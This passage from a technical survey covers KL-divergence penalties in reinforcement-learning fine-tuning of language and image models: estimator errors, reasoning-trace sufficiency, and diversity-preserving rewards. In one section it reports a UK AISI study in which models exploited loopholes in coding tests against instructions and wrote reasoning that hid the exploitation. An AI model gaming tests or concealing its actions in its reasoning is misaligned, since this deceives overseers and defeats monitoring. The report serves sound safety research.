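The other property, sufficiency, is whether the trace contains enough information to reach an answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the trace with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass without containing every necessary step.

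Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and algorithmic problems, with a reward for the answer alone. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case, by the end of training on a number puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B was writing the placeholder text from its prompt, "reasoning process here", as its reasoning.

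Many of these tasks may not require written reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, training the same model to answer directly gave about 5 points higher accuracy than training it with reasoning. Training with reasoning was about 18 points more accurate on the tasks where at least one score was high. The results were also better on difficult competition maths, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

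The reported training details list no KL coefficient, so these results show the effect of outcome rewards, not of a KL penalty. Even the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective could lower causal importance, since a large reward makes the correct answer likely after almost any trace. Sufficiency is a better test of preservation because, at the optimum, it should match the reference model's within correct answers and within wrong ones, but the task averages combine the two groups.

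Tasks on which the starting model scored higher tended to have higher final scores, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 512 traces from a stronger model, without training it on the answers. With this step, causal importance after reinforcement learning rose from 0.05 to about 0.4, sufficiency rose from less than 0.1 to about 0.75, and accuracy also improved. Rewarding either property directly also raised both scores without lowering accuracy, though this deliberately changes which traces lead to each answer.

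Other work also finds that training data matters. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a study of chess, models first trained to predict the best move directly later wrote reasoning inconsistent with their chosen moves. Models first trained on sequences of several moves performed about as well and reasoned consistently. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that reinforcement learning can make traces more informative about how a model reached its answer, but that the effect depends strongly on the data.

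### Changing the strength of the penalty

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a KL penalty can keep reasoning from disappearing. Their reward for a trace is the log probability that the model gives to a known reference answer y* after that trace. If the model that computes this probability is frozen, the optimal trace distribution is

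Q*(z) ∝ P(z) P(y*|z)^{1/β}.

With β = 1, this is P(z|y*), the reference model's distribution of traces given the reference answer. A smaller β gives more weight to traces that make the answer more probable, and removing the penalty leaves only the trace or traces that make it most probable.

In the experiments, the model that computes the reward changes during training, but removing the penalty has a similar effect. The table shows average trace lengths in tokens, including a few formatting tokens. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long answers.

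| Model and dataset | Before training | After training without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, NuminaProof | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, NuminaProof | 226 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Alpaca | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, Alpaca | 84 | 17 |

The models had almost stopped reasoning, and they predicted the reference answers about as well as models trained to answer directly. Raising the KL coefficient kept the traces longer but lowered the log probability of the reference answer. This is consistent with the original models, which tended to give the reference answer a lower probability after longer traces. The penalty preserved reasoning that didn't help with this reward. The experiment measured the length of the traces, so it doesn't show whether the remaining reasoning was valid.

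On maths problems with checkable answers, the researchers used a KL coefficient of 0.001 throughout, which didn't keep the traces near their original length. With an ordinary reward for correct answers, Qwen's average trace on one dataset grew from 222 to 452 tokens.

Stronger penalties can limit such growth. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that a KL penalty significantly restricted the growth of responses in the Open-Reasoner-Zero project. Skywork-OR1 found that its model stayed too close to the reference and stopped improving. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a coefficient of 0.0001 gave better results than 0.001, and response length followed the same trend. Some recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, but this isn't always safe. In the visual-spatial experiments, training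 without a penalty easily collapsed, and a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this.

### When a penalty makes reasoning less faithful

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether a KL penalty affects how well a model's reasoning matches its actions. They trained models on very hard programming problems whose automatic tests had loopholes. The instructions described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, but the reward depended only on passing the tests and following a reasoning format. The models learned to use the loopholes anyway. The researchers called a reasoning trace unfaithful if it didn't match the output, for example when the trace described an honest attempt but the code used a loophole.

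With a KL coefficient of 0.02, Olmo-3-32b wrote less faithful reasoning in all three runs. In a single run with Qwen-2.5-32b, the share of unfaithful traces rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it. The researchers suspect that the models could find the loopholes without writing about them. Mentioning a loophole would then earn no extra reward, while the penalty would pull the reasoning toward the honest attempts that the reference model usually writes.

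This resembles the answer-only change that Ye and colleagues describe. At the exact optimum, though, the share of unfaithful traces among outputs that use a loophole would be the same as in the reference model. A rise in that share would mean training hadn't reached the optimum. If the reference model already used loopholes mostly without mentioning them, the penalty would preserve that.

Applying the KL penalty to the code but not to the reasoning roughly halved the rate of unfaithful traces. Adding a small penalty for unfaithful reasoning nearly eliminated these traces, but the models with faithful traces misbehaved about three times as often on other tests. UK AISI calls the work preliminary. The experiments used only three simple loopholes that worked on every problem, and a language model judged whether the traces were faithful.

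Faithful reasoning isn't necessarily legible. The available studies of legibility compare different models rather than different KL coefficients. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, evaluate 90,000 traces from 12 models, partly by how useful the traces are to other models. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compares 14 models and finds that DeepSeek-R1 often mixes nonsensical phrases and random words into its reasoning before giving a coherent answer. DeepSeek trained R1 with a KL term in its loss, so a KL penalty doesn't guarantee legible reasoning. Measuring the penalty's effect on legibility would require training the same model with several coefficients and comparing the traces that lead to the same answers.

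## Does language-model training code penalise the KL it names?

Training code often doesn't penalise the KL divergence it names. It can estimate the divergence correctly and still update the model with the gradient of another penalty, or of no penalty at all. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points to such errors in open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. The version of the penalty that GRPO made popular keeps rare tokens more common than the intended penalty would, but it doesn't preserve the reference model's paths to each output.

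### The two parts of the gradient

Researchers call the trajectory KL of a language model, for a given prompt, the sequence KL. Write s_t for the prefix at position t, meaning the prompt and all tokens before that position, and k(s_t) for the KL between the two models' next-token distributions there. Then

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[Σ k(s_t)], with k(s) = KL(Q(·|s)‖P(·|s)).

The prefixes come from the fine-tuned model's own samples. A change to the model therefore affects the sequence KL in two ways: it changes the penalty at each prefix, and it changes how often the model reaches each prefix. The gradient has a term for each:

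∇KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[Σ ∇k(s_t)] + E_Q[Σ ∇log Q(y_t|s_t) × (k(s_{t+1}) + k(s_{t+2}) + …)].

The second term discourages a token y_t if it leads to prefixes where the model departs further from the reference. Code that differentiates the token penalties at fixed prefixes omits this term, even if it handles each token correctly.

In the earlier two-choice example, L always leads to output A, and R leads to a second choice between A and B. The correct value of picking R is 0.288β. Without the second term, the estimate is 0.412β, because the gradient leaves out the 0.124 nats that the second choice adds on average. The trained model then picks R too often. DPOK, the image method discussed earlier, has the same omission.

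### Two estimators in two places

Computing k(s) exactly requires the probabilities of every possible next token, so most code estimates it from the token that the model sampled. The two common estimators are

K1 = log(Q/P) and K3 = P/Q − 1 − log(P/Q),

where Q and P are the two models' probabilities for that token. K3 is due to John Schulman. Both average to the KL, because P/Q averages 1 over samples from Q. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, which *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives as the reasons GRPO uses it.

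In the three-answer example from the first section, suppose each answer is a single token. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives them 20%, 64% and 16%. K1 is −0.916 for A and 0.470 for B or C. K3 is 0.584 for A and 0.095 for B or C. Over samples from the fine-tuned model, both average 0.193, but the standard deviation is 0.55 for K1 and 0.20 for K3.

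The code then turns the estimate into an update, either by subtracting β times the estimate from the reward as a fixed score, as PPO does, or by adding it to the training loss and differentiating it, as GRPO does. The full gradient of an average estimate K over the model's samples is

∇E_Q[K] = E_Q[∇K] + E_Q[K ∇log Q(y)].

Placing the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, and placing it in the reward gives only the second. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared all four combinations. In the table, the slope is the rate at which the penalty appears to change as A's share rises from 20% while B and C stay in a 4:1 ratio. A negative slope pushes A's share back up toward its reference value of 50%.

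| Estimator and place | Slope in the example | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −1.386 | Sequence KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | None | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | −1.875 | Forward KL at visited prefixes | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | +0.489 | Sequence KL minus the forward-KL term | Partial or complete collapse |

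K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient because the only term it leaves out is the average of ∇log Q under Q, which is Σ Q ∇log Q = ∇Σ Q = ∇1 = 0.

**K1 in the loss** keeps only this zero-mean term, so on average it applies no penalty at any value of β. It still adds noise to each update.

Subtracting K3 from the reward can push the model away from the reference. If an answer has become rarer than it was in the reference model, its K3 is large, so the penalty lowers its reward and makes it rarer still. K1 is negative for the same answer, so subtracting it raises the reward and makes the answer more common.

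Using K3 in both places restores the correct gradient. In the example, −1.875 and +0.489 add up to −1.386.

### What K3 in the loss preserves

The gradient of K3 for a sampled token is

∇K3 = −(P/Q) ∇log Q + ∇log Q.

The second term averages to zero. Averaging the first over next tokens from Q gives

−Σ Q (P/Q) ∇log Q = −Σ P ∇log Q = ∇KL(P‖Q).

At each visited prefix, training therefore follows the gradient of the forward KL, which penalises the model for giving too little probability to tokens the reference model would use. The combined update is not the gradient of the forward KL between whole sequences, because the prefixes would have to be sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that it is not a partial gradient of any standard divergence between sequences either.

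For a single choice, this penalty leads to

Q(y) = β P(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Since λ is at most β plus the highest reward, no option falls below β/(β + d) of its reference probability, where d is its shortfall from the highest reward. The reward tilt has no such floor. Suppose β is 0.1 in the three-answer example, where the right answers earn 1 and the wrong answer A earns 0. The tilt gives A a probability of about 0.005%, while the K3 optimum gives it 4.8%.

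In a long response, the floor applies to each token separately, so a particular reasoning trace can still become extremely rare. The paths to an output also lose the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. The next table shows where training with each gradient converges in the two-choice example.

| Gradient | Path L–A | Path R–A | Output A | Ratio of paths to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
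| Full sequence KL | 60.0% | 15.0% | 75.0% | 4:1 |
| Token KL at fixed prefixes | 57.0% | 16.1% | 73.1% | 3.5:1 |
| K3 in the loss | 55.3% | 19.5% | 74.8% | 2.8:1 |

Using K3 in the loss produces almost the intended outputs here, but a clearly different mix of paths. So the earlier result that a trajectory penalty preserves the reference model's reasoning for each answer doesn't apply to training with this loss, even at convergence.

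A third estimator, K2, is half the square of the log ratio. Its gradient in the loss is correct for the token KL, although its average is not the KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a way to report the value of K3 while using the gradient of K2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies K2 to whole sequences because K3 contains an exponential that becomes unstable at that scale. Squaring the log ratio of the whole sequence also recovers the full gradient, whereas summing squared token log ratios still leaves out the effect on later prefixes.

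### How much does the error matter in practice?

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set. They used fresh samples for each update and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at some values. With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed at least partly at every value.

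K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward scored higher. The researchers tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from outside the training domain. The table shows the average relative improvement from using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss. The Qwen figures are for β = 0.05.

| Model | Mathematics | College science |
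|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

A further test with Qwen at β = 0.1 supports the view that the gradient is responsible. Using either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which corrects the gradient, also beat using K3 in the loss alone.

Higher values of β lowered performance, and when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the version without a penalty did best. These results therefore don't show that a penalty improves scores. Compared with K1 in the reward, K3 in the loss kept the sequence-level forward KL from the reference lower and the model's choices more random. This fits the derivation, although they say that it doesn't explain the difference in scores.

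Tang and Munos found less difference during reward training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with β = 0.001. At a given sequence KL, K3 in the loss gave about the same reward as a correct gradient. They suggest that forward and reverse KL are nearly equal while the model stays close to the reference. Shah and colleagues instead compare the methods at a fixed β, which can produce different amounts of drift under each, so part of their gap may come from the strength of the penalty.

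The error mattered much more when the models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. With K3 in the loss, the sequence KL fell little. A correct gradient for each token reduced it, and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster. Removing noise from the full gradient, for example by counting only the log ratios from the current token onward, sped this up further.

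### Stale samples

The derivations assume the samples come from the current model, but training software often generates a large batch and uses it for several updates. Agents can take minutes to finish a task, so workers keep generating with old checkpoints while training continues. Zhang adds that even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities. When the sampling probabilities differ from those of the model being trained, none of the four combinations gives the correct sequence gradient.

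K3 in the loss can become especially unstable. Suppose a token has a probability of 10% in the reference model and 0.01% in the current model. Each time the token appears in the data, K3 pushes its probability back up with a weight of about 1,000. In fresh samples, the token would appear about once in 10,000 draws. If the data came from an older checkpoint that gave the token a probability of 5%, these large updates would happen 500 times as often.

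*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects this by multiplying K3 by Q/Q_old, where Q_old is the model that generated the sample, and differentiating the product. The P/Q terms cancel, which leaves

(Q/Q_old) log(Q/P) ∇log Q.

The weight in the example falls from about 1,000 to about 0.014. The correction matters even for fresh samples, where Q/Q_old is 1, because the ratio's gradient isn't zero and supplies the missing part of the token gradient. The correction doesn't include the token's effect on later prefixes, and the prefixes still come from the older model. An exact correction for the prefixes would multiply the ratios of all preceding tokens, but that product varies enormously over a long response.

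A penalty can still be useful with stale data. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a number puzzle with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which set roughly how many updates old the samples could be. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but not with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward, or no penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed under a sparse reward when the researchers removed a KL penalty toward the model that had generated the data. That penalty limits how far the model moves between batches, not its total distance from the original model.

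### Averaging over response length

GRPO's usual loss divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response therefore add the same amount to the measured penalty, although their total log ratios are 1 nat and 10 nats. The reward part of the loss is also divided by length, so a long response has less influence on the update as a whole.

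With K1 in the reward, dividing by the response length need not change the optimum. At the reward tilt, r − β log(Q/P) is the same for every response to a prompt. If the code subtracts the average of this quantity over responses to the same prompt, every response has a score of zero, which stays zero when divided by the length.

With the penalty in the loss, the reward and penalty terms don't cancel response by response. Early tokens can lead to both short and long responses, and the short ones then have more influence on how training changes those tokens. Even for K1 in the loss, the average gradient is no longer zero. It becomes β times the gradient of the average of 1/length, so minimising the loss slightly favours longer responses. Shah and colleagues largely avoid this by dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

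### Do current recipes keep the penalty?

Leading open recipes differ on whether to keep a penalty toward a reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) keeps one with the corrected form of K3, but reports that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026) removes the penalty from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models using GRPO with settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models. It also mentions reference models in its training software, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the penalty remains.

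Smaller projects have practical reasons to drop the KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, trains without one because the model and its reference didn't both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. Shah and colleagues note that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL loss entirely.

There is also evidence that the penalty doesn't always prevent the behaviour it is meant to stop. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from another language model, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar exploitation of the scores at every weight and with no penalty.

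KL divergence has returned as a training objective in its own right. *GLM-5* ends training with a stage that pulls the model toward its earlier checkpoints, to recover skills lost during successive rounds of training. This stage scores each token only by its own log ratio, so it leaves out the token's effect on later prefixes. *DeepSeek-V4* merges more than ten specialists into one model by minimising the reverse KL to each. It computes the KL over the whole vocabulary at every token, because estimates from single sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. This removes the need to choose between K1 and K3, but differentiating the exact token KLs at fixed prefixes still gives only the first part of the sequence gradient.

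Another approach keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the latest model. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the original model produces the best response fairly often. Ordinary training with a fixed reference first makes that response exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises and the gradients are exact. A penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal final model is too weak to prevent this. Resetting the reference allows a stronger penalty in each round. Huang and colleagues name ProRL and DeepSeek's GRPO training as examples of such resetting.

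Resets also change what β means. If every round reached its exact optimum, n rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) n times, giving the same optimum as one round with coefficient β/n. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same optimum as one round at 0.01. The model would still keep the original proportions among responses with equal rewards, but it could move much further from the original model than the stated β suggests.

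## What is preserved when training stops short of the optimum?

Before training reaches the optimum, a trajectory penalty still limits changes to the outputs, because the trajectory KL is never smaller than the output KL. But the penalty no longer guarantees that the model keeps the reference model's paths to each output, and the trajectory KL can be large even when the outputs haven't changed. Training code for image models often replaces the trajectory KL with a penalty on changes in velocity, which is equal to it only under certain conditions.

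### How loose is the bound?

In the three-path example, suppose training swaps the probabilities of the common path to A (0.4) and the rare one (0.1). The trajectory KL is then

0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.3 × log 4 ≈ 0.416.

The output KL is zero because A and B still have a probability of 50% each. But a model with the same trajectory KL could produce A anywhere from 8% to 92% of the time.

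A small trajectory KL limits how much the output distribution can have changed. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the trained and reference models' output distributions is at most the square root of half the trajectory KL. If the trajectory KL is 0.01 nats, the probability of any set of outputs differs between the two models by at most about 7 percentage points.

One can also ask how far the model is from the optimum instead of how far it is from the reference. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) uses the identity from the first section, in which the objective falls short of its best value by β times the KL from the reward tilt. The same identity holds for whole trajectories. Since the optimal model keeps the reference model's paths to each output, the chain rule splits the shortfall in two:

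shortfall/β = KL(Q_T‖reward tilt) + E_{y∼Q_T}[KL(Q(·|y)‖P(·|y))].

A model close enough to the optimum therefore has nearly the right outputs and nearly the reference model's paths. How close is enough depends on β. If the objective is 0.01 below its maximum and β is 0.1, the errors in outputs and paths add up to 0.1 nats. If β is 0.001, they add up to 10 nats, which allows very large changes. So when the penalty is weak, a nearly optimal objective is little evidence that training has preserved the paths.

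The proportions between paths can also change during training and then return. Suppose gradient ascent adjusts one score for each of the three paths, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With the earlier reward, where exp(r/β) is 3 for A and 1 for B, the common path to A gains faster at first because its score receives a larger gradient. The ratio between A's two paths rises from 4:1 to about 4.9:1 when A's share reaches 69%, then falls back to 4:1 as A approaches 75%. The path term at the peak is only about 0.002 nats, but a run that stopped there would not have kept the original ratio.

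### How image models came to use the bound

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argued that a language model's KL penalty covers the whole sequence of tokens, but that for an image model it makes sense to compare only the finished images. To get a usable penalty, they proved that the output KL is at most the sum of the KLs for the individual denoising steps, and penalised that sum instead.

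*DLPO* (2024) applies the same bound to models that generate speech. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) gives a similar reason for using trajectory KL in flow models: these models' estimates of output probabilities are unreliable.

The difference between the bound and the output KL can be large for continuous processes too. Suppose a two-dimensional process has a standard Gaussian distribution at every time and a noise level of 1. Fine-tuning adds a rotation about the origin, by one radian over the whole run. The distribution is the same in every direction, so the rotation doesn't change it at any time, and the output KL is 0. But the trajectory KL is 1 nat, because the rotation changes which outputs tend to follow from each starting point.

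### From denoising steps to velocities

A flow model's network predicts a velocity, so developers often penalise the squared difference between the fine-tuned and reference velocities, averaged over randomly chosen times. This is convenient because it doesn't require output probabilities or a record of the sampling steps. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that computing a KL from a noiseless flow's output probabilities takes a lot of computation, since each probability requires an integral along the trajectory. It describes ORW-CFM-W2, which instead uses a Wasserstein penalty, based on how far samples have to move. In the loss that Passaro and colleagues derive for ORW-CFM-W2, this penalty is the same squared velocity difference that other methods use in place of a KL.

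For a sampler with Gaussian steps, the squared difference becomes the trajectory KL if it has the right weight at each time. Take the memoryless sampler described earlier, with time running from 0 at the noise to 1 at the image. Its drift is 2v − x/t, so a velocity change of Δv changes the drift by 2Δv. Girsanov's theorem divides the square of this change by twice the noise variance, 2(1 − t)/t, which gives

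KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[∫ t/(1 − t) × ‖Δv(X_t, t)‖² dt].

The weight is zero at the start and grows without limit near the finished image. Other noise schedules need different weights, and no weights work without noise.

Anil and colleagues prove that the same integral can equal the output KL. Their theorem uses a standard Gaussian as the reference, but the argument also works for other references. The proof requires each velocity field to be the one that a flow model would learn from its own outputs. In that case, both models relate images to noise in the same way, so the path term is zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that two such fields differ only by a multiple of the gradient of the log ratio between the noised distributions. Partway through training, a network may learn a rotation that leaves every distribution unchanged. Such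 a rotation does not have this form, and the integral is then only an upper bound on the output KL.

Practical methods often use other time weights. RAM, a fast method by Bergmeister and colleagues (2026), gives the most weight to noisy images and the least to nearly finished ones, the opposite of the memoryless KL. The choice of weights affects what the penalty protects. Consider a small change in the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian and a small change in its variance that have the same output KL. The velocity penalty is twice as large for the change in mean as for the change in variance when all times have equal weight, and about 2.7 times as large with RAM's weights. In this example, the velocity penalty is relatively weak against a loss of variety, which is one of the main things developers want it to prevent.

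### Restricted models and uneven weights

Training may also stop short of the optimum because the model can't represent it. Developers often freeze most of a network and train a small addition, as Yang and colleagues do with a side network that corrects a frozen image model. In the two-choice example, suppose training can adjust only the first choice, between L (which always leads to A) and R. With an output penalty, the model can still reach the intended 75% for A by picking L more often, but with a trajectory penalty it stops at about 69%.

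The weights on the steps can have a similar effect. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) lets the penalty on the control vary over time and proves that a decreasing weight is equivalent to the ordinary trajectory KL plus extra KL penalties on the first part of the path. For example, doubling the weight up to time s adds a second KL penalty on the path up to s. In the two-choice example, doubling the coefficient for the first choice also reduces A's share to about 69%, although it changes the paths in the opposite direction.

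| What training can change | Penalty | Share of A | Ratio of paths to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choices | Trajectory | 75% | 4:1 |
| First choice only | Trajectory | 69% | 10:1 |
| First choice only | Output | 75% | 14:1 |
| Both choices | Trajectory, doubled on the first choice | 69% | 2.7:1 |

These are the best results each setup can reach, so longer training would not restore the reference model's 4:1 ratio in the last three rows.

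### Turning an output penalty into a reward

Passaro and colleagues add a penalty on the output distribution itself. Their method, Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), maximises

E_Q[r(y)] − γ R(Q_T) − β KL(Q_T‖P_T),

where R is a convex measure of some unwanted property of the output distribution, such as lack of variety, and γ sets its strength. The difficulty is that R applies to the whole distribution, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each image. DFR therefore asks how R would change if the model produced a particular image slightly more often. If this would increase R, the image's reward goes down; if it would decrease R, the reward goes up.

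Suppose R is half the probability that two random outputs are the same. For outputs A and B with probabilities q and 1 − q, that is

R = ½[q² + (1 − q)²].

The rate of change is q for A and 1 − q for B, so each output's reward falls by γ times its current probability. If A makes up 75% of outputs, its reward falls by 0.75γ and B's falls by 0.25γ. The optimum is still a reward tilt, but the reward now depends on the optimal distribution itself. With γ = β and the rewards from the three-path example, A settles at about 68% instead of 75%. During training, DFR recalculates the adjustment from the current model's outputs. It does not differentiate through the measure R or the task reward, so either can be a black box.

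The researchers tested three measures:

- Maximum mean discrepancy rewards an image for being far from the current model's other images and close to the reference model's images. It compares images in Stable Diffusion's own compressed representation and needs no other network.
- The Fréchet distance compares the mean and covariance of image features with those of the reference model.
- DreamSim diversity rewards an image for looking different from the model's other images for the same prompt. It doesn't use the reference model's images.

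DFR keeps the velocity penalty as a stand-in for the KL term, for stability and to limit drift. The three measures also fail to penalize some departures from the reference model that a KL penalty would. Two very different distributions can have the same feature means and covariances, and the DreamSim measure would reward unusual images even if the reference model never made anything like them. In the theory, the KL term also guarantees that the optimum is unique.

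### Results with Stable Diffusion 3.5

Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement, and on a task that checks whether text in the image is readable and correct. The original model scored 0.63 on the first and 0.59 on the second. Since models usually lose more variety as their reward rises, the researchers compared the fine-tuned models at the first checkpoint where each reached a given reward.

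Drift is the Fréchet distance between 64 images from the fine-tuned model and 64 from the original for the same prompt. With so few images, its absolute size means little, but it is still useful for comparisons. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt. The table shows results at a GenEval reward of about 0.95, with speeds relative to Flow-GRPO, an earlier method that trains on the sampling steps.

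| Method | Drift | Diversity | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 114.3 | 0.155 | 1 |
| AWM | 158.9 | 0.095 | 8 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144.4 | 0.109 | 24 |
| RAM, velocity coefficient 2 | 117.0 | 0.170 | 57 |
| RAM, velocity coefficient 3 | 113.2 | 0.184 | 44 |
| DFR, maximum mean discrepancy | 111.2 | 0.200 | 41 |
| DFR, Fréchet distance | 111.0 | 0.199 | 36 |
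| DFR, DreamSim diversity | 114.6 | 0.218 | 40 |

Most of DFR's large speedup over Flow-GRPO comes from RAM, the method it builds on. The added rewards lengthen each training step by only 3–9%, but DFR needs more steps than RAM at the same velocity coefficient. The RAM and DFR figures are averages over three runs, while the other methods have one checkpoint each, and most of their speeds come from their own papers.

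RAM reached a reward of 0.96 in all three runs only with a coefficient of 2. At that setting, its diversity was 0.174, compared with 0.193–0.225 for DFR, and its drift was 119.9, compared with 110.8–114.5 for DFR. For text rendering, the DreamSim version had 17% more diversity than the best RAM setting, with about the same drift and training time. The other two versions reduced drift by about 9–11% but took longer to train.

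Simply strengthening the velocity penalty did not produce these gains. On GenEval, a coefficient of 4 caused every RAM run to peak between steps 170 and 240 and then decline. A coefficient of 1 made the runs differ widely in how much they drifted.

Stopping earlier would not have preserved much diversity either. With a coefficient of 1, RAM's diversity on the GenEval prompts fell from 0.302 to 0.179 in the first 30 steps, while the runs took 100 to 210 steps to reach the target reward. Over those 30 steps, the score on ImageReward, the human preference model, rose from 0.84 to 1.12. ImageReward rates one image at a time, so its score doesn't measure the loss of diversity.

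A more diverse model isn't necessarily closer to the ordinary reward tilt, because DFR deliberately changes the target. After training on text rendering, the DreamSim version had a diversity of 0.281 on general prompts, slightly above the original model's 0.274. The experiments show that DFR offers a better trade-off between reward, drift and diversity, but they don't show that it reproduces the reference model's proportions among equally good images.

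### Selecting outputs and training on them

GRAFT, the selection method that Anil and colleagues propose, uses no explicit penalty. For each prompt, it trains on the best K of M images from the reference model. This amounts to an output KL penalty with a reshaped reward equal to β times the logarithm of an image's chance of selection.

If K is 1 and there are no ties, an image survives only if the other M − 1 images all score lower. Write F(r) for the share of the reference model's images that score below r. The chance of selection is then F(r)^(M−1), so the reshaped reward is

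β (M − 1) log F(r).

An image's chance of selection depends only on its rank. With M = 4, the chance is 72.9% for an image at the 90th percentile and 12.5% for a median image. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies.

Selection also limits the output KL from the reference. Keeping the best K of M images can multiply an image's probability by at most M/K, so the KL can't exceed log(M/K), which is about 2.3 nats for the best 10 of 100. But selection still keeps only 10 when all 100 images are almost equally good, and most of the KL may then come from meaningless differences in score.

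These guarantees apply to the selected images, which the network still has to learn to reproduce. A variant called P-GRAFT makes this easier by training only the early denoising steps and leaving the rest to the frozen reference model. It trains on partly denoised images whose finished versions passed selection. In the table, the frozen model handles the last quarter of the steps.

| Measure | Reference | GRAFT | P-GRAFT |
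|---|---|---|---|
| Match between image and prompt, out of 100 | 66.9 | 70.5 | 71.9 |
| Misalignment in page layouts (lower is better) | 0.094 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Distance of layouts from real examples (lower is better) | 8.32 | 10.68 | 9.91 |
| Stable molecules | 90.5% | 90.8% | 92.6% |

The image results are for Stable Diffusion 2. DDPO, a policy-gradient method, scored only 65.7 on the same test, and adding a KL penalty to it did not help significantly. The layout results show that GRAFT's implicit penalty doesn't prevent drift, since both methods moved further from real layouts. For molecules, GRAFT's gain was within the margin of error, even though it used nine times as much sampling as P-GRAFT.

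P-GRAFT did better on these tasks even though its target is generally a weaker version of GRAFT's. In the two-choice example, training only the first choice this way gives A a share of 67% instead of 75%, and changes the ratio between its paths from 4:1 to 9:1. Anil and colleagues explain the advantage as a trade-off. A partly denoised image predicts the final reward less reliably, but the early steps are easier to learn because the distribution is still close to Gaussian noise. In a test that kept the best of 100 images, P-GRAFT scored 71.8 and the reference model scored 66.3. Using the fine-tuned model only for the last quarter of the steps raised the reference score only slightly, to 67.1.

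In the molecule experiments, the selection rule also kept only one copy of each stable molecule. This lowers the reshaped reward of molecules that the model generates often, much as DFR does for similar images. Chen and colleagues similarly reduce the reward for a crystal structure or composition according to how often it has already appeared. In a test with a target density, this increased the variety of chemical compositions. Both rules favour rare outputs over common ones with the same original reward, so they increase variety but do not preserve the reference model's relative frequencies.

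## What does an exact output penalty leave unprotected?

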